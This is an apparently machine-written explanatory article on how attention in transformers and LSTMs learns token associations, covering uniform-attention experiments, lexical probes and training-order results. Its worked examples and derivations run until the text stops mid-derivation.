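# The role of attention in learning token associations in transformer language models

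## What attention does, and what holding it uniform removes

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer's attention component lets the prediction at one point in a text draw on the words before it, and on some of them much more than others. Language models learn which words go together. In a passage about fish, for example, "pond" becomes a more likely next word and "oven" a less likely one. Attention is the only part of a standard transformer that carries information from one word to another, but it can do this without favoring some words over others, so learning these associations may not require that selectivity.

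A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of 50,000 or more. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The loss measures how bad these predictions are. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a body of text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a perplexity of 38 is equivalent to the uncertainty of guessing among 38 equally likely tokens. Training uses gradient descent, which calculates at each step how a small change in each weight (an adjustable number in the network) would change the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate controls the size of the move.

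Every token starts as an embedding, a learned vector. A residual path carries this vector up through the layers, and each layer adds its output to it. A layer usually has an attention part and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network that processes each position on its own. An output matrix turns the final vector into one score per vocabulary token. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total.

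### One attention head

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads working in parallel. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the formula that most models still use. For a position *i* with incoming vector $x_i$, one head computes

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im})}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

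$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

The vector $x_i W_Q$ is the query of position *i*, and $x_j W_K$ is the key of an earlier position *j*. Their dot product measures how well they match. Both vectors have length *d*, and dividing by its square root stops the scores from growing with *d*, which would push the softmax into a region where gradients almost vanish. The sums stop at *i* because a language model must predict each token without using later ones. The first line gives the attention weights $a_{ij}$, which are never negative and sum to one. The head's output is a weighted average of the visible tokens' contributions, and the residual path adds it to the vector already at position *i*.

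A head therefore has two jobs, which the formula separates. The query-key weights, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determine which tokens the head attends to. The value and output weights, $W_V$ and $W_O$, determine what a token contributes once the head attends to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this separation with a thought experiment in which all of a model's attention weights are recorded on one run and reused in a second run on the same text. In a transformer without MLPs, the next-token scores in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens (leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalization), because the only other nonlinear step is computing the attention weights.

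This separation limits what a single head can express, and Elhage and colleagues observed the limitation in the weights of small one-layer models. A token makes the same contribution whichever later token attends to it, and the query-key weights change only the strength of that contribution. If a single head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because "keep" raises "mind" and "bay" together.

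### A three-token example

Suppose that only two tokens, "pond" and "oven", can follow the text "fish in the". Both follow "the" equally often, so the residual path favors neither, and the embeddings hold no information about position. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The head is computing an update for the last token, "the". Suppose its attention scores for "fish", "in" and "the" are 2.08, 0 and 0. Exponentiating gives 8, 1 and 1, and dividing by the total of 10 gives attention weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Suppose also that "fish" adds 3 to the score of "pond" when its attention weight is 1, and that every other contribution is zero. The head then adds 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 to the score of "pond", and the softmax gives "pond" a probability of 0.92.

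With uniform attention, a position with *k* visible tokens gives each of them a weight of 1/*k*, here one third. The same contribution of 3 now adds 1 to the score, and the probability falls to 0.73. If "the" could attend only to itself, "fish" would have no effect.

| Attention at "the" | Weight on "fish" | Added to the score of "pond" | Probability of "pond" | Loss if "pond" comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
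| Selective | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Uniform | 1/3 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Itself only | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

So uniform attention weakens the association but doesn't remove it, and the weakening increases with the length of the text. If "fish" were one token among 300, it would add only 0.01 under uniform attention, while query-key weights that gave it a score of about 7 would restore the full 0.8. But a real passage about fish is likely to contain "water", "swim" and "net" as well, and under uniform attention their small contributions add up. The average therefore captures the general subject of a passage well, but mostly loses the effect of a single decisive word in a long text.

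Uniform attention also removes information about token order, at least within one layer. "In fish the" would produce the same update at "the" as "fish in the". Stacking layers restores a little of this information, because the second position averages over two tokens and the third over three, so the vectors that reach the next layer depend on which tokens came first.

So far the contribution of 3 has been an assumption. Could training produce it while attention stays uniform? In a simple example, each contribution is a free number that starts at zero, so "pond" and "oven" each have a probability of 0.5, and the training texts are "fish in the pond" and "bread in the oven". Gradient descent changes each contribution by the product of the learning rate, the attention weight and the prediction error. With a learning rate of 0.6, the first text raises the contributions of "fish", "in" and "the"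 to "pond" by 0.6 × 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.1 and lowers their contributions to "oven" by the same amount. The second text does the reverse for "bread", "in" and "the". When the two sets of changes are added, those for "in" and "the" cancel, so "fish" favors "pond" and "bread" favors "oven".

The contrast between the two texts linked "fish" to "pond", without any step in the calculation that selected "fish" as the important word. The method can therefore easily learn spurious links. If "in" had occurred only in texts about ponds, it would have acquired the same link to "pond" as "fish" did. In a real transformer, the contributions are also products of several matrices and cannot change this freely, so the arithmetic shows only that such learning is possible in principle.

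### Associations and the counts behind them

A token association is a learned tendency for one token to raise or lower the probability of another. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) give the examples of "bird" and "flew", and "country" and "capital". They also count the interchangeability of "car" and "truck", though these two words fill the same slot more than they predict each other.

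The kind of count behind an association determines how much of the transformer is needed to learn it. Unigram frequencies, meaning how often each token occurs overall, don't depend on context, so a model that has learned only these makes the same prediction at every position.

A model can learn many associations between neighboring words without attention, because predicting from bigram statistics, meaning how often one token directly follows another, requires only the current token. Elhage and colleagues describe a transformer with no layers, in which the embedding goes straight to the output matrix. At best, this model can approximate bigram probabilities. Larger models keep this direct route as part of the residual path, where it often seems to help with pairs that no general grammatical rule would predict, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The route no longer holds the complete bigram table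 in these models, since the rest of the network also predicts some of those pairs.

Bag-of-words statistics count which words occur together in a stretch of text, ignoring their order. To learn them, a network must move information between positions, because "fish" may appear twenty tokens before "pond", but it does not need to select "fish" from among those twenty tokens.

Im and colleagues write both the bigram and the longer-range counts as tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The bigram entry for token *i* followed by token *j* is

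$$B_{ij} = P(i)\,P(j \mid i) - \frac{P(i)}{|V|}$$

where $P(i)$ is the share of tokens in the training text that are *i*, $P(j \mid i)$ is how often *j* comes next after *i*, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The subtraction makes each row sum to zero. For longer-range links they define a context entry, which measures how much *j* tends to appear anywhere before *i* in sequences of length *T*:

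$$\Phi_{ij} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k} P(\text{token } k{+}1 \text{ is } i \text{ and token } m \text{ is } j) - \mu_j$$

Here $\mu_j$ is again a centering term. The factor 1/*k* weights each of the *k* preceding tokens equally, as uniform attention does.

The two tables capture different relations. Im and colleagues computed them for TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories, with the vocabulary limited to its 3,000 most frequent words. Among the strongest bigram partners of "red" are "ball", "car", "dress" and "truck", things that a children's author would describe as red. The strongest context partners of "fish" include "pond", "lake", "water" and "boat". These lists describe the stories and don't show what any model learned from them, but they show that averaging over all the preceding words, without selecting among them, preserves a great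 deal of recognizable meaning.

### Mixing without selecting

A model with uniform attention can still pass information between positions, while a model with no attention cannot. In *Deconstructing Attention*, Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025) trained language models of about 500 million parameters from scratch, changing only the attention part. In one version they replaced attention with another MLP, so no information passed between positions. Its perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, was 993.5. That is about 300 times better than random guessing, and Xue and colleagues think such a model probably picks up unigram or bigram patterns. In two other versions, information did pass between positions, but the attention weights were the same for every text. The network computed them from random embeddings in one version and from a fixed passage in the other. Perplexity fell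 to 84.8 and 79.1, compared with 38.1 for ordinary attention.

If we take logarithms to convert back to loss, the fixed patterns give about three quarters of ordinary attention's improvement over no mixing. This doesn't exactly measure the effect of uniform attention, because a fixed pattern, unlike a uniform one, can favor recent tokens. But it shows that mixing helps a lot even when it doesn't depend on the content of the text.

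Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, found a similar gap in an already trained model. They took RoBERTa, a transformer that reads text in both directions, and replaced its attention weights with each head's average over many texts. They then trained a small classifier on top of the altered model. The score for finding the names of people, places and organizations fell from 0.92 to 0.89 with the averaged weights, and to 0.55 when each token could attend only to itself. For labeling parts of speech, letting each token attend only to itself lowered the score only from 0.93 to 0.87, presumably because most words' parts of speech can be identified without context. Some of the damage in these tests may come from giving the network attention patterns it never trained with, so the figures are a rougher guide than those of Xue and colleagues.

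Some predictions do depend on which earlier tokens attention selects. Suppose a story introduces a character called Mira Tolvane and, two pages later, the current token is "Mira". The next token should be "Tolvane", but the model can't have learned that association from the training text, because the name is new. Transformers handle such cases with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token, attend to the token that followed it, and raise the probability that the same token follows again. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tests for these heads by giving the model a repeated sequence of random tokens, where ordinary associations are useless.

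The mechanism uses two heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token into the position just after it, so the position of "Tolvane" holds information about "Mira". At the later "Mira", the second head's query matches this information, so the head attends to that position and copies "Tolvane" into the prediction. Olsson and colleagues stress that this is an algorithm and not a stored table, since it works for any pair of tokens. Uniform attention could at best raise the probability of every word that has appeared in the story, without singling out the one that came after "Mira".

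### Four interventions that are easy to confuse

Researchers have restricted attention in several ways to find out what selection adds, and the literature does not always distinguish between them. In the first three below, attention is fixed, meaning that the weights do not depend on the input, but in the last they do.

| Intervention | Source of the attention weights | Depends on the input? | Can favor particular words? |
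|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform attention | 1/*k* for each of *k* visible tokens | No | No |
| Fixed random attention | A random draw before training | No | No, only arbitrary positions |
| Fixed average attention | The mean of a trained head's weights over many texts | No | No, only positions that training favored |
| Frozen query-key weights | Query-key weights left at their random starting values | Yes | Yes |

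The fixed average restricts a model less than it might seem to, because it preserves whatever training had already learned about useful positions. If a trained head nearly always attends to the previous token, its average does the same, and replacing the head's attention weights with the average changes almost nothing. Hassid and colleagues found that about 90% of their averaged patterns concentrated on the token itself or its neighbors. They applied the average to finished models, while Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, substituted it in selected heads halfway through training and let the value and output weights go on learning. Both designs test whether a model can do without variable attention after having had it. They don't show what a model would have learned without it from the start. Both also differ from pruning, which deletes a head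 along with all the mixing it does.

Random patterns avoid that problem because they aren't learned. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci et al., 2025) introduces a model of this type called MixiT, in which a fixed random matrix determines how positions mix. The matrix can have negative entries, so they are not strictly attention weights, and a token's contribution may enter with its sign reversed, which cannot happen with uniform attention.

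Frozen query-key weights are the most misleadingly named of the four, because the attention pattern still varies with the text and changes during training. The scores come from multiplying the text's vectors by $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Those matrices stay fixed, but the embeddings and earlier layers that produce the vectors are trained, and training can shape the vectors so that even random matrices give high scores to the right tokens. Dong and colleagues tested this kind of model on a retrieval task, in which the model sees up to 30 pairs of tokens and must then supply the partner of one of them. An ordinary transformer scored 100%, the model with frozen query-key weights 97%, and MixiT 11%. The frozen model had also formed induction heads. Surprisingly, then, selection can arise without training the matrices that normally produce it, so an experiment with frozen query-key weights is not evidence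 about learning without selection.

### Two questions about learning

The arithmetic above suggests that a model can learn associations without selective attention. In *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021) found that older, recurrent networks still learn word associations when attention is held uniform. Experiments that fix attention from the start of training are needed to show how far this holds for transformers, and for which associations.

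Showing that a transformer can learn associations with uniform attention does not show that ordinary transformers learn them before their attention becomes selective. In normal training, attention is not held uniform and all the weights change at once. A model that could learn "fish" and "pond" from plain averages might still learn to single out "fish" at the same time, or sooner. Finding out which happens first requires either calculating how fast each weight matrix grows from its starting values or examining checkpoints, the copies of a model that its developers saved during training.

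## Translation and classification models trained with uniform attention

Snell and colleagues directly tested whether a network can learn word associations when its attention weights every input word equally. They trained each model twice, once normally and once with uniform attention throughout, and compared what the uniform model had learned with where the normal model attended. For example, if the uniform model had linked the English word "dog" to the German "Hund", the comparison would show whether the normal model attended to "dog" when producing "Hund".

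The models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which were commonly used for translation before transformers replaced them. An LSTM processes a text one word at a time and updates a state vector after each word. In a translation model, an encoder processes the input sentence and produces one state per word. A decoder then generates the translation, also one word at a time. Before each output word, it compares its own state with all the encoder's states, converts the scores into attention weights with a softmax, and takes the weighted average of the encoder's states. A small network combines this average with the decoder's state to compute a probability for every possible output word. Snell and colleagues also trained text classifiers, which are similar but produce a single output, such as "positive" or "negative". All their models had a single attention head, except in one experiment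 with eight heads.

Holding attention uniform restricts an LSTM less than it restricts a transformer, because an LSTM's state carries information from each word to the next regardless of the attention weights. In translation and classification, the associations link an input word to a word in another language or to a label, rather than to another word in the same text.

### How closely the associations match attention

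To measure the associations, Snell and colleagues defined a lexical probe:

$$\beta_{t,l} = N([h_l, s_t])_{y_t}$$

Here $h_l$ is the encoder's state at input position *l*, $s_t$ is the decoder's state at output position *t*, *N* is the small output network, and $y_t$ is the correct output word. The probe is the probability that the model gives the correct word if it attends only to position *l*. It needs no extra training because it uses the model's own output network. As long as $h_l$ mostly holds information about the word at position *l*, a high probability means the model associates this word with the correct output.

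They then measured how often the uniform model's probe agreed with the normal model's attention. For each output word in a held-out set, they found the input position that the normal model attended to most and checked whether the probe ranked it in the top 5% of positions, which in a 14-word sentence means first. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews labeled positive or negative, the probe ranked it that high 53% of the time, against 5% by chance. On IWSLT14, a set of German talks translated into English, it did so 36% of the time, against 7% by chance.

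Two normally trained models do not attend in exactly the same way, so 100% is not a realistic standard for judging the 36%. For comparison, Snell and colleagues trained a second normal model from a different random start and measured how well its attention agreed with the first model's final attention as training went on. They recorded the second model's accuracy at the first step where this agreement was higher than the uniform probe's. If that accuracy is close to the final accuracy, the uniform probe predicts attention about as well as a nearly finished model's attention does. For translation, accuracy is the share of output words that the model predicts correctly when given the correct preceding words.

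| Dataset | Agreement: uniform model's probe | Agreement: normal model's own probe | Agreement by chance | Accuracy at matching step | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Classification* | | | | | |
| IMDB film reviews | 53 | 60 | 5 | 87 | 90 |
| Amazon product reviews | 52 | 62 | 6 | 82 | 90 |
| Yelp business reviews | 18 | 35 | 6 | 90 | 96 |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 20 | 25 | 8 | 78 | 84 |
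| AG News | 39 | 48 | 6 | 94 | 96 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 65 | 63 | 5 | 91 | 94 |
| *Translation* | | | | | |
| Multi30k image captions | 31 | 49 | 7 | 43 | 66 |
| IWSLT14 talks | 36 | 55 | 7 | 36 | 67 |
| News, Italian to Portuguese | 29 | 52 | 6 | 22 | 55 |
| News, English to Dutch | 36 | 60 | 6 | 19 | 63 |
| News, English to Portuguese | 36 | 65 | 6 | 19 | 68 |

*All figures are percentages.*

In translation the match is clearly partial. On IWSLT14, the second model's attention began to predict the final attention better than the uniform probe did when the model was getting 36% of words right, compared with 67% at the end. The gap looks larger in BLEU, a standard score that compares whole translations with human ones. The model scored 6.7 at that step and 33.0 at the end. For English to Dutch, the scores were 0.9 and 29.4, so the model could hardly translate when its attention became a better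 predictor than the uniform probe. These matching points are approximate because Snell and colleagues evaluated the translation models at only a few early steps and then every 2,000 steps.

Good scores are easier to achieve in classification, where they are much better, because a classifier can be accurate well before its attention settles. On Yelp, the second model was already 90% accurate when its attention first agreed with the finished model's more than 18% of the time. Raw agreement is probably the better measure for classifiers, and it varies widely.

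The agreement figures also vary between versions of the study. *Understanding Attention Training via Output Relevance* (2020), an earlier anonymous draft with slightly different models and smaller test sets, reports 18% for IMDB and 58% for Yelp, almost the reverse of the later figures. Every dataset is above chance in both versions, so the general finding seems reliable, though the figure for any one dataset is not. All the figures are slightly inflated because Snell and colleagues report the highest value that each uniform model reached during training. The agreement is also mostly limited to the top-ranked position. When they compared complete rankings of input positions, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance, IMDB scored 13 and IWSLT14 scored 9.

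The 2020 draft has some evidence on whether associations or selection forms first when attention is free to change, which the results above don't show. The evidence comes from LSTMs trained normally on a translation task and on an artificial task that requires spotting a keyword. Averaged over 50 runs, the position with the highest probe value began to match the final attention pattern sooner than the attention weights did. So in these LSTMs, associations formed before selection in ordinary training too.

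### What uniform attention learns from

With uniform attention, every word in the sentence gets equal credit for every word in the translation. How can a model learn the right pairs from that? Snell and colleagues answered with a simplified model that they could analyze. They replaced each encoder state with a plain word embedding, ignored the decoder's state, and reduced the output network to a single matrix *W*:

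$$p = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} W e_{x_l}\right)$$

The input has *L* words, and $e_{x_l}$ is the embedding of the word at position *l*. This model makes the same prediction at every output position, so it can at best predict which words appear somewhere in the translation. Word order has no effect in either the input or the translation.

Let $\theta_{i,o} = W_o \cdot e_i$ be the score that input word *i* gives to output word *o*, where $W_o$ is the row of *W* for *o*. Training starts from random high-dimensional vectors, which have length close to 1 and are almost perpendicular to each other. All the scores therefore start near zero, and every output word starts with a probability of about $1/|O|$, where $|O|$ is the number of output words.

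Now take one sentence pair in which *i* appears *n* times, and one position in the translation, where the correct word is *y*. Leaving out the learning rate, gradient descent changes the embedding of *i* by

$$\frac{n}{L}\left(W_y - \sum_{o'} p_{o'} W_{o'}\right)$$

To see how this changes $\theta_{i,o}$, take the dot product with $W_o$. Because the rows of *W* are almost perpendicular, nearly everything disappears except the product of $W_o$ with itself. The score therefore rises by about $\frac{n}{L}(1 - 1/|O|)$ if *o* is the correct word and falls by about $\frac{n}{L} \cdot 1/|O|$ if it is not. Gradient descent changes *W* as well, which has the same effect again and doubles the total. Adding up all output positions and all sentence pairs gives the rate at which the score grows when training begins:

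$$\frac{d\theta_{i,o}}{d\tau} = 2\left(C_{i,o} - \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{o'} C_{i,o'}\right), \qquad C_{i,o} = \sum_{\text{pairs}} \frac{(\text{count of } i \text{ in input})(\text{count of } o \text{ in output})}{L}$$

The table *C* counts how often an input word *i* and an output word *o* occur in the same sentence pair, with less weight for long inputs. The probability that *i* alone would give to *o* grows in proportion to the same quantity. An association therefore starts to grow if *i* occurs with *o* more often than with the average output word. *C* is a bag-of-words statistic, like the context table that Im and colleagues define for text in one language.

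The simplified model describes the uniform LSTM well on some datasets and loosely on others. Using the same top-5% measure, Snell and colleagues found that the two models' probes agreed 82% of the time on IMDB, but only 39% on IWSLT14 and 34% on Multi30k.

The same counts were in use long before neural translation. Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1993), in *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation*, described a series of increasingly detailed methods for learning translation from pairs of English and French sentences. The simplest, IBM Model 1, assumes that a French word is equally likely to come from any position in the English sentence. Training repeats two steps. The first divides the credit for each output word *o* among the input words, giving word *i* the share

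$$\frac{t(o \mid i)}{\sum_{i'} t(o \mid i')}$$

where $t(o \mid i)$ is the current estimate of the probability that *i* translates to *o*, and the sum runs over the words of the input sentence. The second step adds up these shares over all the sentence pairs and rescales them into new probabilities. If all the probabilities start out equal, each of the *L* input words gets a share of 1/*L*, and the first set of totals is exactly the table *C*. (Brown and colleagues also include an empty word, for output words with no source, which makes the share 1/(*L*+1).)

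### Separating "good" from "film"

For example, suppose the training data consists of two pairs: "film good" with "Film gut", and "film bad" with "Film schlecht". Each input has two words, so each time two words occur together, their entry in the table increases by 1/2.

| | Film | gut | schlecht |
|---|---|---|---|
| **film** | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **good** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **bad** | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

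The row for "film" already identifies the correct translation, but the row for "good" does not, because "good" occurs once with "Film" and once with "gut". Subtracting the row's average of 1/3 leaves +1/6 for both of them and −1/3 for "schlecht". After the first step, the model can rule out "schlecht" as the translation of "good" but cannot distinguish between "Film" and "gut".

In IBM Model 1, the second pass begins to separate them. Rescaling the rows gives "film" a probability of 1/2 for "Film" and 1/4 for "gut", and gives "good" a probability of 1/2 for each. In the first pair, "film" therefore gets 1/3 of the credit for "gut" and "good" gets 2/3, while the credit for "Film" is still split equally. The new totals for "good" are 1/2 for "Film" and 2/3 for "gut", which rescale to 0.43 and 0.57. A third pass gives 0.36 and 0.64. The probability of "Film" given "good" gradually falls because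 "film" is a better predictor of "Film".

Gradient descent has no step that divides credit, but prediction errors have a similar effect. After the first step, both "film" and "good" raise the score of "Film", while their effects on "gut" cancel. If the step moves each score by its centered count, the model gives "Film" a probability of 0.42 and "gut" 0.33 for the input "film good". Each word appears once in the two-word translation, so both targets are 0.5 and "gut" has the larger remaining error. If each score can change freely, the next step strengthens the link from "good" to "gut" about twice as much as the link from "good" to "Film". Attention stays uniform throughout, as in the earlier example of "fish" and "pond".

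IBM Model 1 uses a formula to calculate, from its translation probabilities, how likely each input word is to have produced a given output word. A neural network instead has to learn its attention weights separately, and may fail to. Brown and colleagues proved that Model 1 reaches the same solution from any starting point with no zero probabilities, but no similar guarantee holds for the LSTMs.

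### When the counts carry no information

If attention depends on associations, and the first associations come from counts, then attention should not develop when the counts carry no information. Snell and colleagues tested this with the task of copying the input to the output. Every input was a different ordering of the same 40 words, so every input word occurred with every output word in every example, and all the entries in the count table were equal. Subtracting the average made every entry zero, so the simplified model could learn nothing.

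Of 20 LSTM runs from random starts, some also never learned to copy and others learned slowly. The theory had predicted these difficulties before they were observed, although one of the researchers had expected the task to be easy for the model. As a control, the researchers drew each input's 40 words from a vocabulary of 60, and all 20 runs succeeded. This version has far more possible inputs, but the counts are now useful because a word in the input always appears in the output, while any other given word appears there only 39/59, or 66%, of the time.

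In another version, each input was an ordering of either words 1 to 40 or words 41 to 80. These counts show which set the output will come from, but not which word matches which. The model had the same trouble as before. Attention therefore needs associations that distinguish between the words within a single input.

The failure rate only partly supports the claim. In the 2020 draft, 11 of 20 runs on the first task reached 90% accuracy within 200 steps, so uninformative counts made learning unreliable but did not always prevent it. A randomly initialized attention head is never perfectly uniform, and some starting values may happen to favor the right positions just enough for the model to learn.

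A follow-up experiment with eight heads fits this idea. Snell and colleagues first trained single-head models and sorted the starting values into good ones, from which training succeeded, and bad ones, from which it failed. They then built eight-head models from chosen starting values. Models with eight bad heads were likely to fail, but one good head was usually enough for a model to learn. Models with eight random heads nearly always learned, which is about what one would expect if one good head suffices. If 9 in 20 starting values are bad, the chance that eight independent ones are all bad is below 0.2%. One head can perform the copying, so the extra heads helped the model find a solution that it could already represent with one.

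A single lucky head is only part of the explanation. The draft reports results for every combination of five good and five bad heads. Of the 31 combinations with only bad heads, 22 failed, but the other 9 succeeded even though none of their heads could learn the task alone. Of the 992 combinations with at least one good head, 19 failed.

For the classifiers, Snell and colleagues tested the dependence in another way. They trained only the attention layer of a randomly initialized model and froze the rest. With no meaningful associations in the frozen parts, the attention that developed had little in common with normal attention. On IMDB, the position it weighted most heavily matched the normal model's 9% of the time, compared with 53% for the probe of a model trained with uniform attention. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which consists of short sentences from film reviews, the difference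 was much smaller, 14% against 20%.

### Why attention often lands on telling words

A classifier's largest attention weights are often on words that matter for the decision, such as "wonderful" in a positive review. Training doesn't require this, and researchers have built classifiers that are just as accurate but attend to irrelevant words. Snell and colleagues explain the usual pattern by the order of learning. The model first learns which words go with which label, and then learns to attend to those words. To support this, they estimated how strongly each word influenced the prediction. The most influential word was in the top 5% of words ranked by the probe for the model trained with uniform attention 62% of the time on IMDB and 65% of the time on 20 Newsgroups.

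Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, had made almost the same argument for classifiers and worked out the mathematics in more detail. They give each word two numbers. The polarity score $s_j$ says how strongly word *j* points to the positive label (above zero) or the negative one (below zero), and the attention score $a_j$ determines its attention weight $\alpha_j$. The score of the whole text is the weighted average $s = \sum_j \alpha_j s_j$. For a text with label *y* (+1 or −1) to which the model gives probability *p* of the correct label, gradient descent pushes the attention score in proportion to

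$$y\,(1-p)\,\alpha_j\,(s_j - s)$$

When training starts, the polarity scores are all close to zero, so the last factor, $s_j - s$, is close to zero too and attention hardly changes. The polarity score, however, is updated in proportion to $y(1-p)\alpha_j$, which is already substantial when attention is uniform. Words that appear mostly in positive texts soon get positive scores and words that appear mostly in negative texts get negative ones, while the updates for words that appear equally in both roughly cancel.

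Once the polarity scores differ, training also changes the attention scores. Suppose a positive review reads "a wonderful film", and the model has learned a polarity score of 3 for "wonderful" and 0 for the other two words. With uniform attention, the text's score is the average, 1. The push on the attention score of "wonderful" is then proportional to (3 − 1)/3, or 2/3, and the push on each of the others to −1/3. "Terrible" in a negative review gains attention in the same way, because both *y* and $s_j - s$ are negative.

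The attention score is a dot product divided by a scaling factor. When that factor is large, another term in the full equations can push the attention scores of positive and negative words in opposite directions. Sun and Lu observed this on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank with a factor of 100. Positive words got lower attention scores than neutral words, but the model still classified 81% of texts correctly because the polarity scores were fine.

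A factor of 10,000 makes the attention weights almost equal. With this factor, accuracy on IMDB's long reviews was 89.3%, compared with 89.2% for a factor of 10, but accuracy on the much shorter sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank fell from 82.2% to 79.6%. A factor of 0.001 reduced accuracy on IMDB to 55.5%, barely better than guessing. This factor multiplies the scores by a thousand, so the softmax probably puts nearly all the weight on one word before the model has learned which words matter.

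Later proofs support this order of learning in simple attention models. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2025) proved that after one step of gradient descent, a classifier's embeddings reflect how much more often each word occurs with one label than with the other. If each text contains only one informative word, further training then leads attention to select it, provided that attention settles into a stable pattern. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) proved that a shallow transformer fails to learn to detect a particular symbol when training updates attention for one step and then the output layer, but succeeds when training starts with a step on the output layer.

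### Where the argument breaks down

Snell and colleagues describe their account as an approximation, and they looked for cases where it fails. One weak point is its assumption that information about a word stays in the state at that word's position. Reviewers objected to this assumption because earlier research had shown that information spreads between LSTM states. To see how much this matters, Snell and colleagues trained a classifier with uniform attention to detect whether the word "1" appeared in a sequence of 40 words.

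Early in training, the probe was highest at the keyword, as they had hoped, lower at the next position, and lower still at the end of the sequence. After much longer training, it was highest at the last position, and its value at the keyword had fallen to about the average. The LSTM had carried the keyword's information along the sequence, and nothing in training with uniform attention favored keeping it there. This probably also explains why agreement with normal attention rose and then fell during uniform training on the real datasets, and why Snell and colleagues report its highest value. A one-layer transformer without an LSTM does not have this problem, because each token's contribution depends only on its own embedding and position, but in deeper models attention in one layer mixes the vectors that reach the next.

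The second assumption is that attention should go to the position with the highest probe value. That holds when there are only two possible outputs, but not always with more. Snell and colleagues give an example with three input positions and three possible output words, where the first output is correct:

| | Score of output 1 (correct) | Score of output 2 | Score of output 3 | Probability of output 1 |
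|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attend to position 1 only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Attend to position 2 only | 0 | −10 | 5 | 0.007 |
| Attend to position 3 only | 0 | 5 | −10 | 0.007 |
| Half on position 2, half on position 3 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 | 0.86 |

Position 1 has by far the highest probe value, but the best attention gives it no weight. Positions 2 and 3 each rule out one wrong answer, and averaging them rules out both. To see whether such cases are common, Snell and colleagues trained a translation model on Multi30k with a simpler output layer that let them calculate the best possible attention weights exactly. The position with the most weight was among the top 5% by the probe for 53% of output words. They regard this as strong agreement, and it is far above chance, but for almost half of the words the probe did not rank the best position that highly.

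The most serious failure occurred on a task where the counts were good enough to learn the right associations. Snell and colleagues again drew 40 words from a vocabulary of 60, but the model had to output them in a scrambled order that was the same for every example. The count table is identical to the one for ordinary copying, so the model learns the same associations under uniform attention. It learned ordinary copying perfectly within 300 steps every time, but it never learned the scrambled version. Snell and colleagues attribute the difference to the LSTM, which easily learns attention that moves steadily from left to right. The model could learn which input word matched each output word, but it could not use those associations to produce attention weights that jumped around the sentence.

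## Why a transformer's attention weights grow last

Snell and colleagues trained LSTMs that learned word associations first and selective attention afterwards. Im and colleagues derived a similar order for transformers in which every weight is free to change from the first step. Attention starts out nearly uniform because the starting weights are close to zero, and it stays that way for a while because gradient descent can hardly change the query-key weights until the other weights have grown.

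### The simplified transformer

Im and colleagues analyzed a transformer with several layers, one attention head per layer and no MLPs. It keeps the residual path and the rule against attending to later tokens. Each token enters as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in its own slot and a 0 in the slot of every other token in the vocabulary. Every weight matrix therefore has a row and a column for each token, and each entry links two tokens, so the weights can be compared directly with tables of word counts.

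The query and key matrices always act together, so Im and colleagues merge them into one query-key matrix, written here as $W_{QK}$. They do the same with the value and output weights of each head, written $W_{VO}$ and called the value matrix below. The model's final output matrix, which produces the next-token scores, is *U*. With one layer, the scores at position *t* are

$$\Big(x_t + \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj}\, x_j W_{VO}\Big)\, U, \qquad a_{tj} = \text{softmax}_j\big(x_t W_{QK}\, x_j^\top + p_{t-j}\big)$$

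The number $p_{t-j}$ is a learned preference for tokens at a particular distance, which lets a head favor recent tokens whatever they are.

Training uses plain gradient descent on the whole training set, with a constant learning rate $\eta$. After *s* steps, the product $x = s\eta$ measures how far training has gone. (This *x* has no subscript, unlike the token vectors $x_t$.)

### The first three steps

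Let $r_t$ be the prediction error at position *t*: the one-hot vector of the token that actually came next, minus the predicted probabilities. Each step of gradient descent adds the following averages, taken over all positions in the training text and multiplied by the learning rate:

$$\text{output matrix: } \; x_t^\top r_t \qquad\qquad \text{value matrix: } \; \Big(\sum_{j} a_{tj}\, x_j\Big)^{\!\top} r_t\, U^\top$$

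$$\text{query-key matrix: } \; \sum_j a_{tj}\,(g_{tj} - \bar g_t)\; x_t^\top x_j, \qquad g_{tj} = x_j W_{VO}\, U\, r_t^\top$$

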